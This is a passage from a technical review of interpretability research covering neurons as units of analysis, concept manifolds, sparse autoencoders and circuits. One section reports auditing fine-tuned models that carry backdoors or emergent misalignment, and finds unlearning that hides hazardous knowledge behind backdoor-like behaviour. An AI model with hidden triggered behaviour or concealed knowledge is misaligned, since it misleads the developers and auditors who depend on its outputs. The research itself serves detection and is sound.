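A sparse autoencoder is a second network that engineers have to train on billions of activations, and it reconstructs them imperfectly. The bank's model already has its own units, the neurons in its MLP layers, which the engineers could examine instead. For several years most interpretability researchers thought this was nearly hopeless, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

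### What a neuron computes

Unlike the residual stream, a layer of neurons has preferred axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately. Each neuron is therefore a real unit of the computation, whether or not it matches a concept people would recognise.

Many current language models use a type called the SwiGLU neuron, which takes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ instead of one. With "gate" weights $g$ and "up" weights $u$, its activation is

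$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the up sum controls the sign of $a$.

Suppose a neuron in the bank's model has a gate that opens on loan forms and an up sum that is positive for colons and negative for bars. If the gate sum is 2 and the up sum is 3, the activation is about 5.3. With bars, an up sum of −3 gives about −5.3. If $w$ makes "decline" more likely, the neuron pushes old forms (colons) towards a decline and new forms (bars) away from one. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe each separately. A closed gate can also leak a little. For example, a gate sum of −2 and an up sum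 of −3 give an activation of about 0.7.

### The case against neurons

The standard counterexample is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites a chosen neuron as much as possible, produced images with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting something that cats and cars have in common, and called it polysemantic. Such neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

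The same paper described a car detector that seemed to feed into a group of dog neurons. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons and later neurons reading it out.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two more reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Representations appear to change from layer to layer, so a vector that means "Paris" at layer 10 might mean something else at layer 20. Many neurons also seem to take part in recalling a single fact, which makes it hard to trace an error to one neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that principal components gave a more complete and understandable account of AlexNet, an older image classifier, than neurons did.

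Polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition, though. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "car" along (1, 1) and "dog" along (1, −1). Each neuron's value depends on both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as dimensions, so there is no superposition.

### Rereading the car and the dog

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), rejects both InceptionV1 examples, which he helped publish. His working hypothesis, in an essay he calls informal, is that networks mostly put related things in the same neuron, and that weak tools and flawed architectures made these groupings look arbitrary.

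*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives the new reading of 4e:55, which is that the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat excite it, and round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. The old visualizations misled people because InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, and the visualization procedure could raise the neuron's activation by adding whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to excite the neuron the way real photographs do, and also looked at its negative pole.

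This contradicts what Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, and it should be easy to check. They tested their curve detectors on plain synthetic curves, and someone could test 4e:55 the same way on plain V shapes with no fur or chrome. The V-shape explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

Cammarata found that no later part of the network recovers "car" from the combination in the dog neurons. 高 reports that his team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs in photographs often fit this description, as do cars seen from the front. Cammarata also says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind, so the field's picture of superposition in a real vision model rested on one case.

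Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific car models. This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size does not need hard-to-interpret neurons, but weaker evidence about the original network. For the original, he relies on having retrained the old architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons as they developed.

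The most direct challenge to superposition is an experiment by Cammarata. According to 高, he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so all information had to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable, and one, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

That looks like the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues saw when a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. But their artificial features were independent of each other, so the network couldn't merge them into a broader category, as it could with curves at different angles. Both results could be right, in which case the dispute is about how much of what a language model learns resembles the curves.

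Cammarata's findings about sparse autoencoders are harder to assess. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises him as finding that the autoencoders mostly recover copies of existing neurons. 高 reports that the autoencoders' latents respond several times more broadly than the neurons do. A copy of a neuron can't respond that much more broadly than the neuron itself, so the two accounts must describe different latents or different dictionaries.

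### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he classifies roughly 90% of neuron poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% as having two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

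Most of the argument is about the offshoots, which Cammarata attributes to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern extends to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

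This mechanism is plausible but risky to argue from, because almost any two concepts can be connected in enough steps. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli. A record of what the neuron responded to at each stage of training would support such a story much better than a list of what it responds to at the end.

For debugging, the history matters less than Cammarata's emphasis on it might suggest. If the bank's engineers ablate the "iy" neuron, they also interfere with "do it yourself", even if the two came to share a neuron for a good reason.

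### Pruning, modes and descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, supply the measurements that the essay mostly lacks. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They began by zeroing the weakest neuron activations on every forward pass. Removing 92.2% of the activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so describing only a neuron's strong activations may capture most of its effect. They also had to use double-negative activations, the small values that leak through a closed gate, to restore reasoning after pruning, which suggests that a small rise in average loss can hide damage to a particular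 ability.

Tigges and colleagues next asked what each neuron does in different contexts. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two passages about different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

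Clustering finds groups in almost any data, so they also ran baselines with random directions. If random directions had one dominant mode as often as neurons do, the result would come from the clustering procedure or the text it ran on. They conclude that neurons are meaningful units of computation.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model given only a description could tell passages on which the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If both error rates are 5% and the neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, it will be active in only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out. Random text also contains few of the near misses that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend.

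The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description, and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. It reversed 73% of the part that could be reversed. So if ablation raised the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that could be reversed, the predicted values would reverse about 0.058. The agents could also write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that is wrong about what excites the neuron.

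In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most of the older evidence came from looking at the inputs on which a neuron was active. Shone and Dunlap look at the other end, the vector $w$ that it adds to the stream. They read these vectors with the J-lens, which comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens allows for what the remaining layers usually do to a vector. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement: nudge the stream at layer $l$, record how the final layer moves, and average over many positions and prompts. This gives a matrix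 $J_l$, and the scores for the neuron's output are

$$w\,J_l\,W_U, \qquad J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^L}{\partial x^l}\right]$$

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the same word even though the inputs are unrelated and an automated description of them did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

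They tested the objection about layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. The objection about facts is still partly right, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons do generally represent concepts related to the fact. If the bank's model had the wrong capital for some country, the engineers could probably interpret the neurons involved but shouldn't expect to fix the error by editing one of them.

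### Detection, steering and hidden behaviour

Shone and Dunlap then tried the neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for each task, based on the neurons' top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings. Neither method needed labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained classifier is normally the better choice for someone who already has good labels. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering. A neuron is already a kind of steering vector, which the network applies only when the gate opens. To steer, the experimenter adds the neuron's $w$ whenever they like.

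The results on fine-tuned models matter more for debugging. Shone and Dunlap studied model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault, and compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Some of the models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others had the misalignment that Betley and colleagues described, which spreads beyond the fine-tuning task, or traits picked up from innocuous-looking data. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions that neurons already had from pretraining.

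They also examined "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some worked somewhat like a backdoor. A developer who checked only the model's answers would have thought the unlearning had succeeded.

### Weak activations, "one thing" and the choice of text

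All of these percentages depend on how weak an activation the researchers count, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, and counting weak activations tends to add related topics like these. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. He didn't want to give a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

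The pruning results support focusing on strong activations, but only on average. The 2.9% increase would raise a loss of 2 to about 2.06, which doesn't rule out a rare fault that depends on thousands of weak activations adding up. The bank's wrongful declines might be such a fault.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning measurement on 23 open models, with the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The figure from Tigges and colleagues also leaves out a "shared expert" that is active on every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though a better ranking would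 need only 12%.

The title of that reply is stronger than these measurements justify, since they don't test whether each neuron has one job. They do show that a network can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are clean, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, however accurate each one is. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

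Whether a neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of taste. The "John" neuron has one job if judged by its output, but its inputs concern both an evangelist and a piece of hacking software. An engineer who ablated it to fix an error about one could damage answers about the other. In a related example from Cammarata, a tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Better tools do show that some apparent mixtures are a single job, but a researcher who keeps searching until each mixture makes sense as one job will classify very few neurons as mixtures.

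The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results are based on and proposes harder ones: gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Faults often show up on unusual inputs, so a description that holds only on ordinary web text could fail on the inputs engineers need to debug.

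Superposition would remain even if every neuron were perfectly clean. If a layer in the bank's model has 16,384 neurons and each adds its own vector to a stream of 4,096 numbers, those vectors can't all be perpendicular. Attention also adds to the stream, so a description in terms of MLP neurons would be incomplete. An engineer may therefore still want a dictionary to find out what the stream contains at some position, even if the neurons explain much of how it got there.

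*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports how some other researchers reacted to the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

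### An experiment that would separate the two views

Both sides accept that many neurons respond to more than one concept. They disagree about whether the main concept a neuron responds to predicts the others. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron to save space, many combinations should work almost equally well, and copies of a model trained from different random starting points should end up with different ones. If neurons develop by recursive generalization, the other concepts should be closely related to the main one.

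A researcher could train several such copies and list each neuron's jobs, including those that appear only in weak activations or on strange text. A judge would then see one neuron's main job and try to pick its second job from ten candidates. The nine wrong candidates would be jobs of other neurons, each as common in the text as the right one. The judge should succeed about 10% of the time if the folding is arbitrary, and much more often if it comes from recursive generalization. Running the same test on random directions and on sparse autoencoder latents would show whether the result is specific to neurons. Success would be even stronger evidence if the judge saw only a checkpoint from halfway through training and had to pick the job that the neuron would acquire next.

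inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% figure. If its labellers know all of a neuron's jobs before they decide whether those jobs are related, they will have the same freedom to find a connection that makes the original figure hard to interpret.

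## Manifolds: concepts stored as curves and surfaces

Latents and neurons both break an activation into separate parts, each present to some degree. This suits some concepts less well than others, such as the days of the week, which follow a repeating order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a ring.

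The ring takes up two dimensions, so a single direction couldn't represent it. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, would have the same value along an axis from the centre through Monday. But one number, the angle around the ring, is enough to identify a day. Researchers call such a shape a manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept's value changes. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) requires that each value of the concept has its own point and that the point moves continuously as the value changes.

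### Directions, planes, clusters and curves

Suppose the bank's model stores the month of an application on a ring. The plane containing the ring is a subspace, but it also includes points inside and outside the ring that don't represent any month. Engineers who found the plane would therefore know where to look, but not what shape was there. Clustering would give them twelve groups of activations but wouldn't show that December is next to January. The ring also differs from a direction, because moving around it leads through the year and back to the start instead of giving more of the same thing.

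The word "manifold" is also used loosely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say they use it partly by convention and partly in hope, because nobody knows whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. *Why Steering Works* (2026) and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) use it to mean the whole region where ordinary activations lie. An edit can push an activation out of that region even when no particular concept's ring is involved.

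Rings probably come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that the time between two months alone determines how often they appear near each other. They prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such data give each month coordinates that are sines and cosines of its place in the year, so the months form a loop. The loop remains even when they delete every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

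A ring that comes from word statistics might play no part in how a model works out its answers, so it needs a causal test. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions about adding days or months. Moving an activation around the ring changed the answer as they predicted.

### How a dictionary can represent a ring

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present in the input:

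$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds, where $S$ is the small set of active concepts. On a loan form, $x$ might combine a point on the ring of months, a point on a curve for the applicant's age and a point along the direction for the old layout. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the familiar sum of feature directions. They use the model to make their definitions exact and don't claim that real networks follow it.

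The best outcome for a sparse autoencoder is called subspace capture. A dictionary captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most $k$ latents can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For a ring, $k$ is 2.

Their recovery theorem guarantees capture under three conditions. Some $k$ directions in the dictionary must span exactly the flat space that contains the manifold, the dictionary must already reconstruct the manifold with a small error, and the absolute value of the dot product between any two dictionary directions must be below $1/(2k-1)$. The latents for those $k$ directions can then reconstruct the manifold by themselves, with an error of about the same order as the whole dictionary's.

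For a ring, the limit on overlap is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. The "elephant" latent that absorbed "begins with e" has an overlap of 0.71 with the more general latent, so a single case of absorption breaks the condition. The proof also replaces the autoencoder's one-pass encoder with a slower search that adds latents one at a time, so it shows what is possible with the directions, but a trained encoder may do worse.

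Rings pose another difficulty because a latent's strength can't be negative, so two perpendicular latents can reach only a quarter of the plane. They can cover a whole ring if it lies inside that quarter, or if the decoder's fixed vector shifts it there. Otherwise, it takes at least three latents. Three directions 120 degrees apart would work, but each pair overlaps by 1/2, which is over the limit.

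Now suppose the dictionary has $n$ latents spaced evenly around a ring of radius 1, and only one can be active at a time. For a point at angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent's direction, the best strength is $\cos\theta$, which leaves an error of $\sin\theta$. The worst points are halfway between two directions, so the worst error is

$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

With seven latents, the error is 0.43, almost half the radius. Getting it below 0.1 takes 32 latents. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, the error disappears, because adding positive amounts of the two can produce any point between them.

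If the only activations are the seven days, seven latents with one active at a time reconstruct them perfectly, and each latent gets a clear and correct description, such as "Monday". But no single latent shows the ring, because the order of the days is recorded only in the angles between the latents' directions. The dot product is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Someone reading the descriptions one by one would have no reason to compute these numbers.

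Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, because each latent covers part of the manifold. They distinguish two forms. In shattering, each latent is active only on its own stretch, as in the example with seven days. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve.

| | Latents used for the ring | Active at one point | Which latents are active together |
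|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About 2 | The whole group | All of them |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few | Almost none |
| Dilution | Many | Several, overlapping with those at nearby points | Some pairs, while others exclude each other |

### What trained dictionaries do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They made 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, and created each activation by adding points from four of them in a 128-dimensional space. They then trained TopK dictionaries with 512 latents, 3 to 25 of them active at a time, and measured how much of each manifold a few chosen latents could explain.

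Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, the dictionaries became diluted. Even the best setting can't have captured everything, since four active latents are too few to span four manifolds when most of them need at least two each.

They then collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, such as colours, ages, temperatures and years, and trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents using five designs. None achieved compact capture. For a typical manifold, the variance explained kept rising as they added latents, and levelled off only when there were far more latents than the manifold needed dimensions. So the dictionaries had kept the geometry but spread it across too many latents.

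For example, some latents for years tracked the last digit and were active for every tenth year, while others tracked the decade. An engineer could accurately describe the latent for years ending in 7 without realizing that it belonged to a curve.

Dilution, like backup attention heads, can also make ablation miss a cause. If five overlapping latents in the bank's model represent ages around 60, ablating one leaves most of the information in the other four.

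### Finding the whole shape without labels

Engels and colleagues connect every pair of latents whose directions have a cosine similarity above some threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster. They then rebuild the activations using one cluster's latents at a time and inspect the result. This works on the seven-day ring because neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so they form a chain. It would fail on a ring that two perpendicular latents capture, since their similarity is zero.

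An automatic test screens the clusters by checking whether each shape can be split into independent features with fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude, if they vary independently, are better treated as two separate features. On a ring, you can infer a lot about one coordinate from the other, however you rotate the axes. The method needed no labels for days or months, but people still looked through plots for circles and designed the arithmetic questions for the causal test.

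Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active. They mark each latent $s_i$ as 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The couplings $J_{ij}$ measure how strongly two latents are linked after controlling for all the others. For example, latents for "income" and "occupation" are often active together in the bank's model, but only because both words appear on loan forms. If a third latent represents loan forms, the coupling between the first two should be close to zero.

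A positive coupling means two latents tend to be active together, as in capture, and a negative one means they exclude each other, as in shattering. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether the activation strengths in each group vary in only a few dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with simpler measures, using labels to pick three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, as did conditional co-activation, the chance that one latent is active when another is. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them well, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find rings in other models.

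The test used only nine latents, and co-activation did as well on it, so there is little reason yet to prefer the Ising model. Fitting the model to a dictionary of 32,768 latents would involve about 537 million pairs. Rare latents also require a lot of data. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in a thousand, they will coincide about once in a million tokens, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell that two latents this rare exclude each other.

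When they ran the full procedure on one Llama dictionary without labels, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't known about, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this last group as a hypothesis and report no intervention on it. They also describe grouping latents after training as "a workaround, not a solution", because diluted latents give a muddled signal.

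Neighbor distance minimization works on the activations directly, without a dictionary. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, assume that some features exclude each other, as "the previous word is Alice" excludes "the previous word is Bob", and that a network stores each such group in its own subspace. To find the subspaces, they rotate the activations with a matrix $R$, split the coordinates into blocks, and choose the rotation that brings each activation closest to its nearest neighbour within every block:

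$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \sum_n \mathrm{dist}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right), \qquad \hat h_n = R\,h_n$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there.

We can see why this works by adding a vertical axis to the triangle of three arrows from the discussion of superposition. The axis holds two more features, one pointing up and one down. Each activation is the sum of one arrow and one vertical feature, at varying strengths. Projected onto the plane of the triangle, the activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a plane that includes the vertical axis, they spread out, because that plane mixes the two groups of features. The method merges two blocks when they share too much information.

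Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information the model is known to pass along, such as the previous token. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (all in one subspace). Their method averaged 0.71, clustered latents 0.56 and random subspaces 0.21. They chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so 0.71 is probably a little too high. On two of the five tests, clustered latents scored higher than their method before adjusting for subspace size.

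Their experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B is closer to debugging. The prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model then has to complete the same sentence. It can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Patching one subspace interfered with recall but not copying, and patching another did the reverse. Someone investigating a wrong answer like this could use such subspaces to find out whether it came from copying or recall. However, the method doesn't find the curve inside a subspace. Its blocks also start at 32 dimensions or more, so a two-dimensional ring would share its block with other things.

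*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model using a manifold, though the work needed a lot of human guidance. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must count the characters already on the line, though it receives only tokens. It represents the count as a position on a curve, and each latent in a family covers a range of counts, much as each place cell in an animal's brain covers a location. The model adds up token lengths to find its position on the curve, and attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can predict the line break.

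The researchers chose the task and knew from the start that the character count mattered. Modell describes their method as training a family of classifiers on ranges of the count, which requires labels. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the approach on open models and again found latents that peak at particular counts. Automatic descriptions of the latents often missed their role in counting, so an engineer relying on those descriptions could easily have overlooked the mechanism.

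### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers usually average the activations for each day of the week and draw a smooth curve through the seven averages. The stretches between days come from the curve-fitting, so they don't prove that there is a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations steadily around the ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the model uses those stretches. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

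The gaps between neighbouring days on the ring don't seem to encode the time of day. Engels and colleagues had reported shifts that would fit this idea, with Monday evening a little closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw them too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while moving it in a direction outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

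Neither uncertainty about the day nor web text filled the gaps between the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

If they are right, seven separate latents describe the days well, and describing them as a continuous ring would be misleading. The error of 0.43 occurs only at halfway points, where the model hardly ever puts anything. Ages and character counts have many more values, so they may still lie on real curves, but someone would need to run the same tests on them to find out.

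### Steering along the curve

Steering from Monday to Thursday usually follows a straight line. If the days lie on a ring of radius 1, the midpoint of that line is 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along a fitted curve in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

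Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering. For days, this deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across days, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times smaller along the curve.

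They steered at layer 28, close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes than at layer 2. The two results are compatible, but smooth steering at a late layer is weak evidence that the model stores anything between the days in earlier layers.

The bank's engineers could run a more careful debugging experiment with a curve than with a direction. They could hold the rest of a form fixed, move the applicant's age along the age curve from 30 to 70, and watch the logit for "decline". A sudden rise at 60 would show them where the model's treatment of applicants changes. If they moved along a straight line instead, they couldn't tell a real threshold from the effect of an activation that no applicant would produce.

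Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the concept's values and their order in advance. They tested only tasks whose answer is the concept itself, and they list refusal and sycophancy as untested. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) dropped the labelled averages and the prescribed order, and their method still reached the target answer on a standard set of four arithmetic tasks. But they call the method "schema-supervised", so it isn't fully unsupervised either.

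### Faults in the distances between concepts

A model could also make mistakes because it represents two concepts too close together. Suppose the bank's model places "retired" very close to "unemployed" and declines solvent pensioners because it treats them much like people without work. Every latent might have an accurate description, and ablating any one of them might reveal nothing unusual, so the engineers would find the problem only by comparing distances between concepts.

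Wurgaft and colleagues describe such a layout in a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position lies on a curve that folds back, so the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other have neighbouring activations. Straight-line distances between activations had almost no correlation (0.06) with distances in the model's output, while distances along the curve correlated almost perfectly (0.99). Straight-line distance can therefore be a poor way to judge whether a model confuses two things, although the researchers don't report any mistakes caused by the fold.

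In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) connect geometry to errors more directly. They fitted circles, lines and other shapes to activations for dates, times and durations. Models did better on tasks where the shape fitted more cleanly. Adding noise to the subspace that held the shape made the models reason worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. This supports the idea that distorted geometry can cause wrong answers, but their method needs labels, and they damaged good geometry rather than repairing an existing fault. None of these studies traced an unwanted behaviour to a misplaced concept and fixed it.

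### Does geometry explain the failures of sparse autoencoders?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds account for many disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries trained separately often contain different latents, they argue, because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. Steering with one latent works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic descriptions fail because a latent makes sense only as part of its group.

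The first explanation has some support. Dictionaries of different designs matched poorly on individual directions but agreed well on the positions of points along a given manifold. The explanation can't apply to everything, though. A smooth ring can be tiled starting from any angle, but seven separate days have one obvious tiling, so latents for days should be fairly stable.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* provides indirect evidence for the explanation of steering. It reports that moving steered activations back towards natural ones gives a better balance between fluent text and a strong effect than steering with latents alone. This shows that leaving the region of ordinary activations does harm, but steering with a latent for a plain yes-or-no concept can also push activations out of that region if the experimenter steers hard enough. The explanation would be more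 convincing if the latents that steer badly were mostly ones that tile a curve, which Bhalla and colleagues didn't check.

The counting latents show how a description can fail when a latent is described without the rest of its group. But a description can also be poor because the latent is active on unrelated things, and describing it with its group wouldn't fix that.

If the dictionary has kept the curve, a classifier with access to all the latents can combine the pieces, so tiling alone shouldn't make it lose to one trained on the raw activations. Tiling might make it lose if the researcher allows it only a few latents. Some steering failures are also unrelated to the path. The "minus" direction that Agarwal and colleagues tried failed as a repair because it carried no information about which signs were mistakes.

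## Circuits: tracing how features produce an output

Latents, neurons and curves describe what an activation contains, but not how the model uses it. Suppose the bank's engineers run their model on a wrongly declined form and find four active latents, labelled "old form", "steady income", "local branch" and "financial risk". The "old form" latent might raise "financial risk", which then raises the logit for "decline". Alternatively, "local branch" might raise "financial risk", while "old form" only helps the model separate field names from entries. The list of active latents is the same in both cases, but ablating "old form" would fix the fault in the first case, and in the second would only make the model worse at reading the form.

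A circuit distinguishes the two cases because it includes the links between units and what passes along them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, define a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation graph that performs a particular task. They also point out that existing search methods treat a circuit as working the same way at every token position. On a loan form, the colon after "Income" and a colon in the middle of a free-text note may do different jobs, so the engineers would want a separate node for each.

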